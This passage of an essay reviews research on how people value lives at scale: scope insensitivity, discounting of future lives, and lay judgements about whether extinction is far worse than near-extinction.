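Concern for birds might reasonably level off as the number of deaths rises. Someone who cares whether the region keeps its waterfowl, rather than about each duck, can stop worrying because 98% of them survive even in the worst version. It is much harder to justify the same levelling off when the deaths are human.

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked participants how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, so the implied price of saving a life fell from about $1,111 to $100. In another task, participants valued a programme that would save 4,500 refugees more highly when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000.

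The researchers called this *psychophysical numbing*, by analogy with the senses. A candle is easy to notice in a dark room but hard to notice in a bright one, and a fixed number of lives similarly seems smaller against a larger tragedy. In the grant question, though, participants may instead have been judging how impressive the institute was, and an institute that saves 9,000 people out of 290,000 has made less progress against its disease. The refugee result is harder to explain this way, because the programme saves the same people's lives whatever the size of the camp.

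In *Proportion Dominance* (2006), Bartels reported that people preferred saving 225 of 300 people to saving 230 of 900. The preferred option saved a larger share of the group (75% rather than about 26%) but five fewer lives. This tendency to let the share of people saved outweigh the number is called *proportion dominance*.

Diminishing concern can't explain this preference. Even on the nearly flat curve from the bird study, 230 lives are worth slightly more than 225, and a ceiling would at most make the two rescues equally good. The preference makes sense only if choosing a programme also determines which disaster happens. People could then reasonably compare how many victims are left, since saving 225 of 300 leaves 75 people to die and saving 230 of 900 leaves 670. But in an ordinary rescue both groups are in danger whatever we do, so the first choice leads to 975 deaths in total and the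 second to 970. The effect shrank when participants reflected, which suggests that some of them came to see the preference as a mistake.

### Seeing one number or both

In the bird study, each person saw a single number. Psychologists call this *separate evaluation*, and contrast it with *joint evaluation*, in which the same person sees the options side by side. People are usually more sensitive to numbers in joint evaluation.

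A likely reason is that a number such as 20,000 is hard to judge on its own. Most people don't know how many waterfowl die in ponds in a typical year, so they can't tell whether 20,000 is a lot. A percentage is easier to judge because everybody knows it runs from 0 to 100. People who see only one option therefore rely mostly on the percentage. When they see 2,000 next to 200,000, they can compare the two numbers.

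This also makes the result of the bird study less damning. Each respondent was asked about only one number of birds, so none of them said that 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds were worth the same. Random assignment makes it very likely that the *average* answer would have stayed about the same if the groups had swapped questionnaires, but no respondent could have noticed this. Boyle, writing 18 years after the study first appeared, conceded that it had asked for a rigour that people don't need when they shop, since shoppers can usually see the alternatives. He cited a comparison by Foster and Mourato in which respondents who chose between options were more sensitive to scope than respondents in a conventional valuation survey, but warned that the choice format may exaggerate how much people would really pay.

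Researchers disagree about which kind of evaluation reveals what people care about. Kahneman argued that earlier surveys had missed the problem because they used joint evaluation, in which the same respondents see several amounts. A person who has just offered $80 to save 2,000 birds will feel some pressure to offer more for 200,000, if only to avoid looking foolish. But the survey gives her no basis for choosing between, say, $100 and $8,000. Joint evaluation is therefore good evidence that people think saving more lives is better, but weak evidence of how much better they think it is.

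### Unit asking

In 2013 Christopher Hsee and colleagues proposed *unit asking*, a way to bring joint evaluation into charity appeals. A donor first says how much she would give to help one person, and then how much she would give to help the whole group. The hope is that she'll notice the group is larger and want her second answer to fit her first. Researchers have since tried the method on judgements about extinction.

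In the original experiment, separate groups of people offered roughly $15 for one needy child and $18 for 20 children, an elasticity of about 0.06. Unit asking raised the amount for the 20 children by 0.88 standard deviations. When the blog Data Colada repeated the experiment in two versions, unit asking again raised the amount, but by only 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations, and the smaller effect was not statistically significant. Even without unit asking, people in both versions gave more for 20 children than for one, so the original insensitivity was not entirely robust.

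Unit asking could raise donations without making donors more sensitive to scope, for example by adding $20 to every gift whether the group contains 5 children or 500. In *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, Maier and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects. They tested the standard method and a sequential version that asked about increasing numbers of people until it reached the whole group. Across four studies with 2,045 participants, they found no evidence that people offered more when the whole group was larger. Both methods seemed to give donations a single boost, which was bigger for the sequential version in three of the four studies.

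Their fifth study, with 537 participants, used contingent valuation instead of donations. This time the answers rose with the number of people, whichever way the researchers asked. That counts against the view that people simply can't process the numbers. It doesn't show that contingent valuation solves the problem, because the bird study used it too.

*The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity* (Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues, 2023) reports three studies in which a total of 3,442 participants were asked to act as policymakers and allocate help to local aid projects. In the first two studies, unit asking lowered participants' motivation to help the group instead of raising it.

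### What explains the flat answers

If people are misapplying a value that grows with the number of lives, their answers should become more sensitive to that number when the comparison is easy or when they think harder. The results on joint evaluation and the shrinking of proportion dominance fit this prediction. So does an experiment in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021), in which prompting people to reflect strengthened their preference for the population with more total welfare. Some philosophers distrust intuitions about very large numbers for this reason.

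The theory of limited moral reasoning by Kanwal and colleagues suggests how the mistake could arise. In their model, someone short of time and attention merges many individuals into one unit and treats them all alike. If she then forms a judgement about "the birds" and forgets to multiply by how many there are, her judgement will not depend on their number.

The donation results fit this explanation less well. People who start with one person and work up to a whole group have plenty of help with the comparison, but Maier and colleagues found that the size of the group made no detectable difference.

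Donors might be doing something other than valuing lives. Kahneman and Jack Knetsch argued that people who answer valuation surveys are buying "moral satisfaction", the good feeling of contributing to a cause. Burrows and colleagues favour a similar explanation for the low elasticities they found. Someone who gives $25 to show that she supports wildlife has no reason to give $2,500 when more birds are at risk. On this view, her donation is not a price per bird, and treating it as one gives absurd results. If a million households each paid the mean of $80 to save 2,000 birds, they would be spending $40,000 on each bird.

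Carson objects that a person's motive is irrelevant to an economist as long as the person would really pay. That is a fair reply if the aim is to predict payments, but a donation is a poor measure of how much someone thinks the lives matter. Limited budgets add to the problem but can't fully explain it. Few households could pay a hundred times $25, but many could pay $50, and the median in the bird study didn't change at all.

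There are also signs that people made up their amounts on the spot. In a companion experiment on oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues asked some respondents to name an amount and others to accept or refuse a fixed price. Only 3% of those who named an amount offered $1,000 or more, but 34% of those asked to pay $1,000 agreed. Respondents who named their own amount also offered more, on average, to limit the damage from small spills alone than from all spills. If the question format can change answers this much, the dollar amounts and any curve fitted to them are weak evidence of settled values.

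The remaining possibility is that concern really does diminish as numbers grow. A real limit should stay in about the same place when the question changes, but so far it has not. Donations barely rose between one child and 20 in Hsee's experiment, but they rose noticeably in Data Colada's replications. In Maier and colleagues' research, donations were flat across group sizes for one kind of question but not for another.

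These results don't rule out a milder version of the view, on which 200,000 deaths are less than 100 times as bad as 2,000, perhaps with an elasticity of 0.7. They don't even show that someone who holds it is inconsistent. But they do make it implausible that people's considered view of human lives has an elasticity anywhere near 0.02. Plain error is the best explanation of proportion dominance, and much of the flatness in donations probably comes from using money to measure something that donors weren't trying to express.

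These rescue studies also stop well short of astronomical numbers. The largest disaster in any of them threatened 290,000 people.

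## Saving lives now or a century from now

The rescue studies varied the number of people in danger, but the danger was always in the present. Economists have also varied when the lives would be saved. They ask people to choose between saving some lives today and more lives later, then estimate how many later lives people value as much as one life now.

### The pollution surveys

*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reported telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households from 1990 and 1991. Interviewers told respondents that, without new programmes, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 in 25 years. The government could afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and Programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. In most versions, interviewers then repeated the question, raising the number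 of lives B would save for people who had chosen A and lowering it for people who had chosen B. Other respondents chose between saving lives now and saving lives 5, 10, 50 or 100 years later.

The programmes were deliberately vague because in pretests with real ones, such as burning hazardous waste, people reacted to the incinerators and ignored the number of future lives.

The median respondent judged saving 2.3 lives five years from now to be as good as saving one life today. For lives saved 100 years from now, the number was 44 (the abstract gives 45, apparently because of rounding).

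The researchers inferred these numbers from the point at which half of the respondents would switch programmes. At 100 years, a small change in the responses could have moved that point a long way. Some 47% of respondents preferred saving 100 lives today to saving 7,000 in a century, so they needed more than 70 future lives for each present one. Only about 3% had exchange rates between 44, the median, and 70. If slightly more people had refused to trade, the median could have been in the hundreds or higher.

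Many of those who refused may have been unwilling to trade, however many future lives were offered in exchange. *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991), an earlier report on two of the surveys, noted that about 44% of respondents around Washington, DC chose to save lives today. This share hardly changed as the number of lives saved in 50 years rose from 1,000 to 15,000. About 10% of respondents at each date chose the future programme even when it saved fewer lives, and some of them said they felt responsible for future generations.

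The reasons people gave make the numbers harder to interpret. In Maryland, nearly half of those who chose the present programme both times picked "lives in the future will be saved some other way" from a list of explanations. Respondents around Washington answered in their own words. Of those who always chose the present, 31% expected technological progress to save future people, about as many said people should live day by day, and 15% said the future is uncertain.

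Someone who expects a cure within a century believes that Programme B will save nobody who would otherwise have died, so her choice of Programme A is not evidence that she values future lives less. Cropper and colleagues repeated their analysis without the people who gave this as their main reason. The average discount rate, the yearly rate at which later lives count for less, fell from about 8% to 6.5% for lives 25 years away, and from about 3% to 2.7% for lives a century away. Optimism about technology therefore seems to explain only part of the result, although the data still included people who shared this optimism but gave a different main reason.

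The estimates also combine a discount for lateness with any tendency to value each additional life less, and Cropper and colleagues acknowledged that their questions could not separate the two. If the value of a rescue is proportional to the number of lives saved raised to the power 0.7, the mild version of diminishing concern that the rescue studies left open, then saving 44 lives is only about 14 times as good as saving one (44^0.7). The median respondent would then value a life in 100 years at about a fourteenth of a life today, rather than a forty-fourth.

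### Choice and matching

Cropper and colleagues used *choice* questions, in which people pick one of two options and the researcher finds the point at which they switch. In a *matching* question, people supply that point themselves, for example by completing the sentence "Saving 100 lives now is as good as saving ___ lives in 25 years".

Both methods should produce the same discount rate, but several studies have found lower rates with matching. *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) reviews possible reasons. People who choose between two options may pay more attention to the delay than to the amounts, while people who fill in a number have to think about the amounts. A choice question may also hint at the answer, which a blank space does not. An interviewer who asks whether to save 100 lives now or 200 later seems to imply that later lives count for less,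 because otherwise there would be little point in asking.

Matching also has drawbacks. Participants often struggle with the idea of two options being equally good, and they find it hard to come up with a number when they have nothing to compare it with. In Hardisty and colleagues' experiments, which were about money, answers to choice questions predicted whether people smoked or paid off their credit cards better than matching answers did. No obvious everyday behaviour could provide the same check on answers about lives a century away.

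In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference* (2003), the economist Shane Frederick used seven methods, including choice and matching, to measure how people value lives saved now relative to lives saved in the future. The 401 respondents' answers varied widely with the question format, and many formats showed no preference for the present generation.

One of those formats offered two programmes that would each save 300 lives. The first would save all 300 in "your generation", and the second would save 100 in each of your generation, your children's and your grandchildren's. About 80% of respondents chose the second. Someone who only counted lives would be indifferent between the programmes, and someone who discounted later lives even slightly would choose the first. The result therefore suggests that people wanted to share the benefit fairly. They may still value a life in their grandchildren's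 time somewhat less than a life today.

Frederick attributes the varying answers to differences in which considerations each question brings to mind. A choice between dates encourages people to think about uncertainty and future technology, while a choice between generations encourages thoughts of fairness. Question order also matters, even within a single format. In Cropper and colleagues' national sample, discount rates for lives were about 20% lower when the questions about lives came before similar questions about money.

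### The British survey

*Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) adapted Frederick's question for a representative British sample of nearly 10,000 people. Roughly half answered questions about health policies. Interviewers visited them at home and showed them a card with three policies that cost the same and would run for 30 years. Policy C was at first an equal split, but the researchers worried that people were choosing it just because it looked fair, so they later replaced it with a policy that favoured future generations.

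| Policy | Own generation (millions of lives) | Children's generation | Grandchildren's generation | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 13% in the first version, 23% in the second |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | 26% in the first version, 22% in the second |
| C, first version | 2 | 2 | 2 | 54% |
| C, second version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 51% |

Every policy saves six million lives, so anyone who discounts later lives at all, and cares about nothing else, should choose A. Graham and colleagues calculated that, at a constant discount rate of 3.5% a year, A is worth nearly twice as much as the second version of C. Yet 73% of respondents who saw that version chose B or C.

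The other half of the sample answered questions about policies to prevent disastrous floods, which the researchers described in terms of damage to buildings and infrastructure. More people chose A (29% and 32% in the two versions), but still a minority. Feelings about the lives of children and grandchildren may therefore explain some of the preference for later generations, but probably not all of it.

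These results are hard to reconcile with the pollution surveys. When both programmes saved the same number of lives, only around one in ten Americans chose the one that saved lives in the future, compared with nearly three quarters of the British respondents. The surveys were carried out in different countries and decades, but their wording is a more likely explanation, because Frederick found similarly large differences within a single study.

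The British question is also biased. "Your grandchildren's generation" suggests particular people whom respondents love or expect to love, and Graham and colleagues accept that family ties probably affected the answers. People may also have been reluctant to tell an interviewer in their living room that they preferred the policy that benefited them most. The survey is good evidence that most people don't want their own generation to come first, but much weaker evidence about how they value strangers in the distant future.

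### Extrapolating to 500 years

If we take the median of 44 at face value, what it implies for lives 500 years from now depends on the curve we draw through it.

One option is *constant exponential discounting*, in which a life loses the same percentage of its weight every year. The number of lives at T years that balance one life today is then

44^(T/100),

which corresponds to a discount rate of about 3.8% a year. Another option is a power law, T^a, where a must equal ln 44/ln 100, or about 0.822, for the curve to pass through 44 at 100 years. Its yearly discount rate is a/T, so the rate is high at first and falls as the date gets further away. Cropper and colleagues fitted a curve of this second kind to their own data and found an average exponent of about 0.80.

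| Years from now | Median in the surveys | Exponential, 44^(T/100) | Power law, T^0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| 25 | 6 | 2.6 | 14 |
| 50 | 11 | 6.6 | 25 |
| 100 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| 500 | not asked | 165 million | 165 |

The two curves meet at 100 years but differ by a factor of a million at 500. Neither fits the shorter periods well, since the exponential curve is always too low and the power law always too high. The medians also come from different places: the national survey for 5 and 10 years, Maryland for 25 and 100 years, and the Washington area for 50 years.

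SoGive's survey allows a rough check, because its respondents compared one life today with lives 500 years from now. The exponential curve predicts that the median person would prefer saving one present life to saving even a million future ones. But respondents who chose the future lives both when there were 1,000 and when there were a million outnumbered those who chose the present life both times by more than two to one. This suggests that the exponential curve's figure of 165 million is much too high, though it doesn't confirm the power law's figure of 165, because SoGive asked a different question in a different country.

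However, a falling discount rate can make a person's plans inconsistent. Someone whose exchange rates match the survey medians values one life today as much as 11 lives in 50 years or 44 lives in 100 years. This means she now values one life in 50 years as much as four lives in 100 years, so she would choose a plan that saves five people in 100 years over one that saves one person in 50 years. If she applies the same exchange rates again after 50 years, she must choose between saving one person immediately and five people in 50 years. Five is fewer than the 11 she would need, so she abandons her plan even though she has learned nothing new.

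Constant exponential discounting avoids such reversals, because the relative weight of lives saved at two dates depends only on the time between them. People who want stable plans therefore have a reason to use it, even though it gives less believable answers about the distant future.

### Whether a later life should count for less

These exchange rates have practical uses. In 1991, a US appeals court overturned rules on asbestos products, partly because the Environmental Protection Agency had discounted the future costs of the rules but not the lives they would save. The government's budget office had long argued that agencies should discount lives at the same rate as money, so Cropper and colleagues found it comforting that their respondents discounted the two at about the same rate.

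The philosophical dispute is mostly about *pure time preference*, which means giving less weight to someone's welfare solely because it comes later. There are good reasons to discount money without this preference. The economist Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1928 that if money earns interest, a pound now is worth more than a pound next year. It doesn't follow that a person's suffering matters less next year. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) makes the same distinction, and also distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting other people's. Uncertainty is another reason to favour the present. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) suggest that people who favour near-term problems may sensibly prefer more certain results.

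Most philosophers reject pure time preference. Henry Sidgwick argued in the nineteenth century that, from a universal point of view, the date of someone's happiness cannot affect its value. Ramsey said that people discount later welfare because their imagination is weak. Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit pointed out that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year counts as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years. They also asked readers to imagine learning, at 21, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second helping of dessert. At almost any constant discount rate, her dessert would have been worth more than the reader's life.

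Others reply that public policy should reflect what the public wants. The economist Stephen Marglin considered it authoritarian to overrule people's preferences about time. The philosopher Robert Goodin responded that policymakers have no more reason to copy people's impatience than their trouble with large numbers. Marglin's argument also depends on the public having a stable preference, which Frederick's results cast doubt on.

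Another defence of discounting relies on special ties. Most people think a parent may save her own child before a stranger, and perhaps a generation may favour its children over remote descendants. Mogensen (2019), in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, defends a version of this view, discounting for kinship, against Parfit's objections and asks whether such discounting is obligatory or merely permissible.

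This defence conflicts with Sidgwick less than it appears to, because special ties affect what a particular person ought to do, whereas Sidgwick was making a claim about which outcomes are better. Someone could accept that a life in 2500 is as valuable as a life today and still think she has a stronger duty to the people around her. SoGive's respondents may have had something like this in mind when they leaned towards saying both that future people matter equally and that people in need now should take priority.

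Special ties would support more or less discounting depending on how quickly they weaken. If they followed genetic relatedness, which halves with each generation of descendants, and a generation lasted 25 years, a descendant would count for a sixteenth as much after 100 years and about a millionth as much after 500. This is again constant exponential discounting, at nearly 3% a year. But closeness need not keep halving. A person may feel much closer to her grandchildren than to people living 300 years from now, yet feel equally distant from people living 300 and 800 years from now.

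### Social distance instead of time

In *Social bias, not time bias* (2024), the philosopher Preston Greene argues that people discount future lives for *social distance*, meaning how close they feel to the people affected, and not for time.

Greene argues, in part, that impatience is about waiting. A child who goes to bed early on Christmas Eve spends less time waiting, which is what bothers her, even though Christmas comes no sooner. Nobody waits through the centuries after their own death, so impatience doesn't apply to them. Greene also cites experiments in which people's preference for having good experiences soon shrank or disappeared when the experiences were someone else's.

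On this account, Cleopatra might care more about her dessert than about a stranger in 2022, but she would care no more about a stranger in 1522. So it would be unsurprising if the yearly discount rate fell with time, as it did in the pollution surveys. Once everyone affected is an equally distant stranger, adding more centuries no longer changes the exchange rate. This gives a third curve for the extrapolation, which might stay near 44, or some other modest number, at both 500 and 5,000 years.

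Part of Greene's case is that pure time preference would be arbitrary, so it would be uncharitable to attribute it to people without good evidence. But people do sometimes make arbitrary judgements, and proportion dominance in the rescue studies is probably one example. The social distance explanation also leaves out the reason many of Cropper and colleagues' respondents gave, that technology would solve the problem. A better test would vary the date and the relationship separately, for example by asking about people in 200 years and in 600 years who share the respondent's language and traditions to the same degree.

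### Moral regard for future people

*Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies, with 1,652 participants, that measured concern for future people without asking anyone to trade lives. Participants gave future generations less moral standing than people alive today. They didn't have to predict whether a pollution programme would still be needed in 100 years, so the choice format and faith in technology are less likely to explain all the discounting in the earlier surveys.

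People who care more about future generations don't seem to care less about people alive today. In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) reanalysed an existing study and ran five new ones, with 4,032 participants in total. People who scored high on a scale of longtermist beliefs, which give great weight to the long-run future, showed more moral regard than others for both future generations and people alive today, including members of other groups. They also identified more strongly with humanity as a whole. This fits Greene's theory fairly well, since someone who feels close to distant strangers now may also feel closer to people who don't exist yet. It also means that a forced choice between present and future lives can exaggerate how much people see concern for the two as conflicting.

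People's regard for the future can also change quickly. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tested appeals to our responsibility for future generations in three studies with 8,775 participants, including a replication in five countries. In one exercise, participants played the role of a committee leader. Syropoulos (2025), in *We asked over 8,700 people in 6 countries to think about future*, writes that such brief, inexpensive exercises can broaden people's moral concern. If so, the limits of that concern are not fixed. The exercises could have prompted participants to apply values they already held, but they could also have signalled which answer the researchers hoped for, a problem that also affected the reminder in the extinction experiment.

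Respondents give up nothing when they include a future generation in their circle of moral concern or choose between imaginary pollution programmes. In *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024) designed an experiment with real consequences. Respondents decide how many meals for homeless people and how much clean water the researchers will donate now or in 20 years, and the researchers compare these decisions with the ones respondents make for themselves. Twenty years is much shorter than a century, but any researcher would find it difficult to promise a donation a century ahead.

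## Whether extinction is judged far worse than near-extinction

In the pollution surveys' scenarios, there would still be people to save in 100 years. Human extinction would remove those people and everyone who might have come after them, so moral judgements about extinction are a natural place to look for the effect of concern about the future.

### Parfit's comparison

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the difference is greater between peace and the 99% war, or between the 99% war and extinction. He thought most people would say the first difference is greater, but he believed the second is "very much" greater. Schubert (2018), in *Psychology of existential risk*, separates Parfit's prediction about most people, which psychologists can test,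 from his ethical judgement, which no survey could settle.

Parfit's argument compares the billion habitable years in Bostrom's estimate with the few thousand years that civilisation has lasted so far. If that whole possible history lasted a day, civilisation so far would take up a fraction of a second. After the war that kills 99% of people, the survivors and their descendants could still live through nearly all of the remaining time.

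Classical utilitarians would agree with Parfit because extinction destroys so much possible happiness. He also expected agreement from people who care little about the sum of happiness but a lot about science, art and progress towards a just world, because the highest achievements in these areas would come in later centuries. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, adds that extinction would mean the loss of human history and heritage. McMahan (1986), writing about nuclear deterrence, argued that asking whether it is "better to be red than dead" is too narrow a way to judge a nuclear war, perhaps mainly because it ignores future generations.

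Whether extinction is judged far worse than near-extinction depends heavily on how much the lost future counts. Suppose eight billion people are alive and a catastrophe kills 80% of them, as in the extinction experiment. That is 6.4 billion deaths, and killing the remaining 20% adds 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only deaths will therefore judge the first 80% four times as bad as the last 20%. To reverse that judgement, the lost future has to matter more than the difference of 4.8 billion deaths. If the future would contain Bostrom's 10^16 lives, each needs to count for only about one two-millionth as much as a present death.

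The calculation assumes that the survivors recover. If killing 80% of people would probably lead to extinction anyway, most of the future is already lost by the time the last 20% die. Someone who cared only about the future should then judge the first 80% of deaths worse than the last 20%, just like someone who ignores the future.

### Zebras, sterilisation and a wonderful future

Schubert and colleagues first checked whether people think extinction is bad. In a sample of 183 Americans, 78% said it was. Participants who expected a better future tended to judge extinction as worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

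The researchers then adapted Parfit's comparison. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because peace has pleasant associations, and lowered 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. They used the plain version, the reminder about the long-term future, the promise of a very good future, and two versions meant to weaken people's focus on the victims. In one of these two, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans, and in the other it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.

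The table gives the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they judged the step from 80% to 100% worse than the step from nobody to 80%.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People whose top cause is existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (27 of 144) | 37% (24 of 65) | 86% (24 of 28) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 35% (55 of 159) | not asked | not asked |
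| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 29% (44 of 153) | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (58 of 147) | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (105 of 157) | 77% (63 of 82) | 95% (35 of 37) |

Parfit's prediction about most people was right in all three samples not selected for their interest in extinction. The American replication showed the same broad pattern as the British study, although the effect of sterilisation was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

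These percentages leave out everyone who did not rank "no catastrophe" best and "everyone dies" worst, between 8% and 34% of each group. Participants gave that ranking after reading their version, so the exclusions could have made the groups less comparable. If we include these people and count them as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figures become 19%, 40%, 38%, 39% and 67%, in the order of the table. The main result still holds, but the zebras, the sterilisation and the reminder now look equally effective, and the plain-version figure for Oxford students drops from 37% to 24%, not far above the public's.

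People who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection were slightly more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.6 for the British sample, which would mean that each extra point on the test raised the odds by 60%. This seems to be a misprint, because the coefficient printed beside it (0.15) gives an odds ratio of about 1.16. The odds ratio for the American sample was 1.2.

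### Whether the prompts reveal a value or supply one

Schubert and colleagues concluded that people feel strongly for the victims and neglect the long-term consequences, so their answers to the plain version may not be their considered views. On this reading, the reminder helps people apply a value they already hold.

The best evidence for this is probably the correlation of 0.51 between how good those participants expected the future to be and how bad they judged extinction to be. Nobody had told them that the future would be good or that its quality should affect their answer. Part of the correlation may come from general cheerfulness, since self-described optimists also judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.32).

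The reminder itself is weaker evidence, because it may only have prompted participants to give that answer. Participants were asked to "please remember to consider" the long-term consequences, with the last three words in bold. They were also told that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members. Some may have changed their answer because they had assumed it couldn't, in which case the reminder corrected a factual belief without changing their values.

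The sterilisation version, in which nobody dies, casts some doubt on the idea that the victims distracted people from their concern for humanity's future. If that idea were right, a large majority should have found universal sterility uniquely bad, but only 47% of the British participants and 29% of the Americans did. The others may have counted the people who could no longer have children, which again makes the first 80% four times as bad as the last 20%. People seem to count whichever individuals the question describes as affected, whether or not those individuals die.

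The people who had chosen existential risk as their most important cause needed no prompt to judge extinction far worse than near-extinction. Schubert and colleagues take this as a sign that the question measures something connected to real behaviour, which seems right. But they recruited this group through the Effective Altruism Newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many members would already have met Parfit's argument or one like it. The group's answers are therefore evidence that people can hold the view stably, but not that the public already holds it implicitly.

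It is also unclear which value the prompts bring out. Promising a future that was wonderful as well as long had a much larger effect than the reminder alone. The total view predicts this because better lives add more to the sum, but the average view predicts it too. Mogensen points out in *Moral demands and the far future* that, on the average view, preventing extinction may have no value if future people would be exactly as well off on average as everyone up to now. It becomes valuable if they would be better off, as this version promised. The two theories disagree enormously about the value of a long future of ordinary quality, but the experiment didn't specify such a future.

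I think most people give the future some weight without being prompted, but few have decided how much. That would explain why large majorities can give opposite answers to the same comparison.

### How likely extinction would have to be

Judging how bad extinction would be does not determine how much a society should do to prevent it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people about both in five studies, four in the United States and one in China.

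Between 66% and 70% of participants in three of the samples said that extinction within the next 100 years would be bad. Most of the others called it neither good nor bad, and between 7% and 9% called it good. When Americans rated reasons why extinction would be bad, they gave the highest ratings to the loss of all human progress, the failure to fulfil a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying.

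The median American put the chance of extinction in the next 100 years at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put the chance this century at 15%. The American figure is close to the 6% that Coleman and colleagues cite from a survey of 80 experts on extinction risk. But the estimates may depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In an older study that asked *when* humanity would go extinct, only 3.1% of participants gave a date within 100 years.

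Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become the highest priority of governments and society. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. For 71% of the American and 64% of the Chinese participants, this threshold was higher than their own estimate of the probability of extinction, so by their own standards extinction was not likely enough for its prevention to come first.

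Yet when the researchers asked the same Americans directly whether reducing the risk of extinction "should be the very highest priority", 62.7% agreed. Since 71.4% gave numbers that implied the opposite, at least 34% of the sample must have contradicted themselves, whatever the right answer is. Some of them may have agreed only because the statement sounded worthy, as SoGive suspected of its own respondents.

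The statement mentioned no competing priorities. When participants in a later American sample ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth.

| Issue | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
| Human extinction | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
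| Car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

The average doesn't show how divided participants were. If every rank had been equally common, the standard deviation would have been about 2.29. It was actually 2.73, which means that answers clustered towards the two ends. A sizeable minority probably ranked extinction at or near the top while many others ranked it at or near the bottom, and hardly anyone may have ranked it sixth.

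### Two attempts to change people's priorities

The required probabilities are so high that Coleman and colleagues suspected people had not taken in the size of the stakes. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they adapted unit asking, a technique from charity appeals. Half of the participants first said how likely an event that would kill everyone in a city of one million would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. Then all participants answered the same question about the whole world.

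When participants thought about the city first, the median required probability for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, and the share of participants whose required probability exceeded their own estimate fell from 75% to 63%. But the city question made no detectable difference when participants weighed reducing extinction risk against healthcare, education, homelessness, transportation, and law and order. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risk), the averages were 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it.

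Even the lower threshold is very high if people are counting lives. A 9.5% chance of killing eight billion people is 760 million expected deaths. Someone who consistently used that threshold could never make saving a city of a million the top priority, even if its destruction were certain. It would be surprising if many participants meant that, though it isn't absurd, since disease kills far more than a million people in a century.

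The other experiment, with 568 Americans, tried to teach the reasoning directly. Half of the participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to estimate how likely an event is and how much harm it would do, and to multiply the two. One example was an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people unless the authorities prepared for it. About 85% of the trainees solved at least two of three practice problems. The researchers told the trainees to apply the method to the questions about extinction.

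The training barely changed the required probability (a median of 20%, against 22% without training) and had no effect on priorities (−0.69 against −0.68), but it lowered people's estimates of how likely extinction is, from a median of 12% to 5%. As a result, the share of people whose required probability exceeded their estimate rose from 61% to 77%, the opposite of what Coleman and colleagues had predicted.

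A lesson in multiplication may be the wrong treatment because it teaches people to multiply a probability by a value, but not what value to put on extinction. Someone who counts eight billion deaths and someone who counts 10^16 lost lives can both multiply correctly and still get answers that differ by a factor of more than a million.

The question about required probability has a related weakness. Expected-value reasoning depends on how much a given effort would *reduce* the risk, and a likely catastrophe that nobody can prevent shouldn't be a priority. About 92% of the first American sample thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people who think this may still doubt that anyone can identify what would work. In every scenario covered by the economic model in *The Paradox of Doom*, a higher risk of extinction also makes people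 more impatient, because it is better to consume now if there may be no future. A higher estimate of the risk could therefore weaken someone's motive to invest in the future. Nobody has tested whether this happened among the survey participants.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. Neither intervention changed them much, but they differed between the two experiments. On the same scale, the average slightly favoured extinction prevention in the city experiment and was clearly against it in the training experiment, which ran only two months later on the same recruitment platform. That gap of about 1.2 points is roughly twelve times the difference the city question made. The experiments had different samples and different preceding questions. Participants in the city experiment had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it came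 about, while those in the training experiment had just estimated how likely extinction was. If the preceding questions caused the gap, the priorities look more like answers people form when asked than fixed views.

### The case for the future-focused answer

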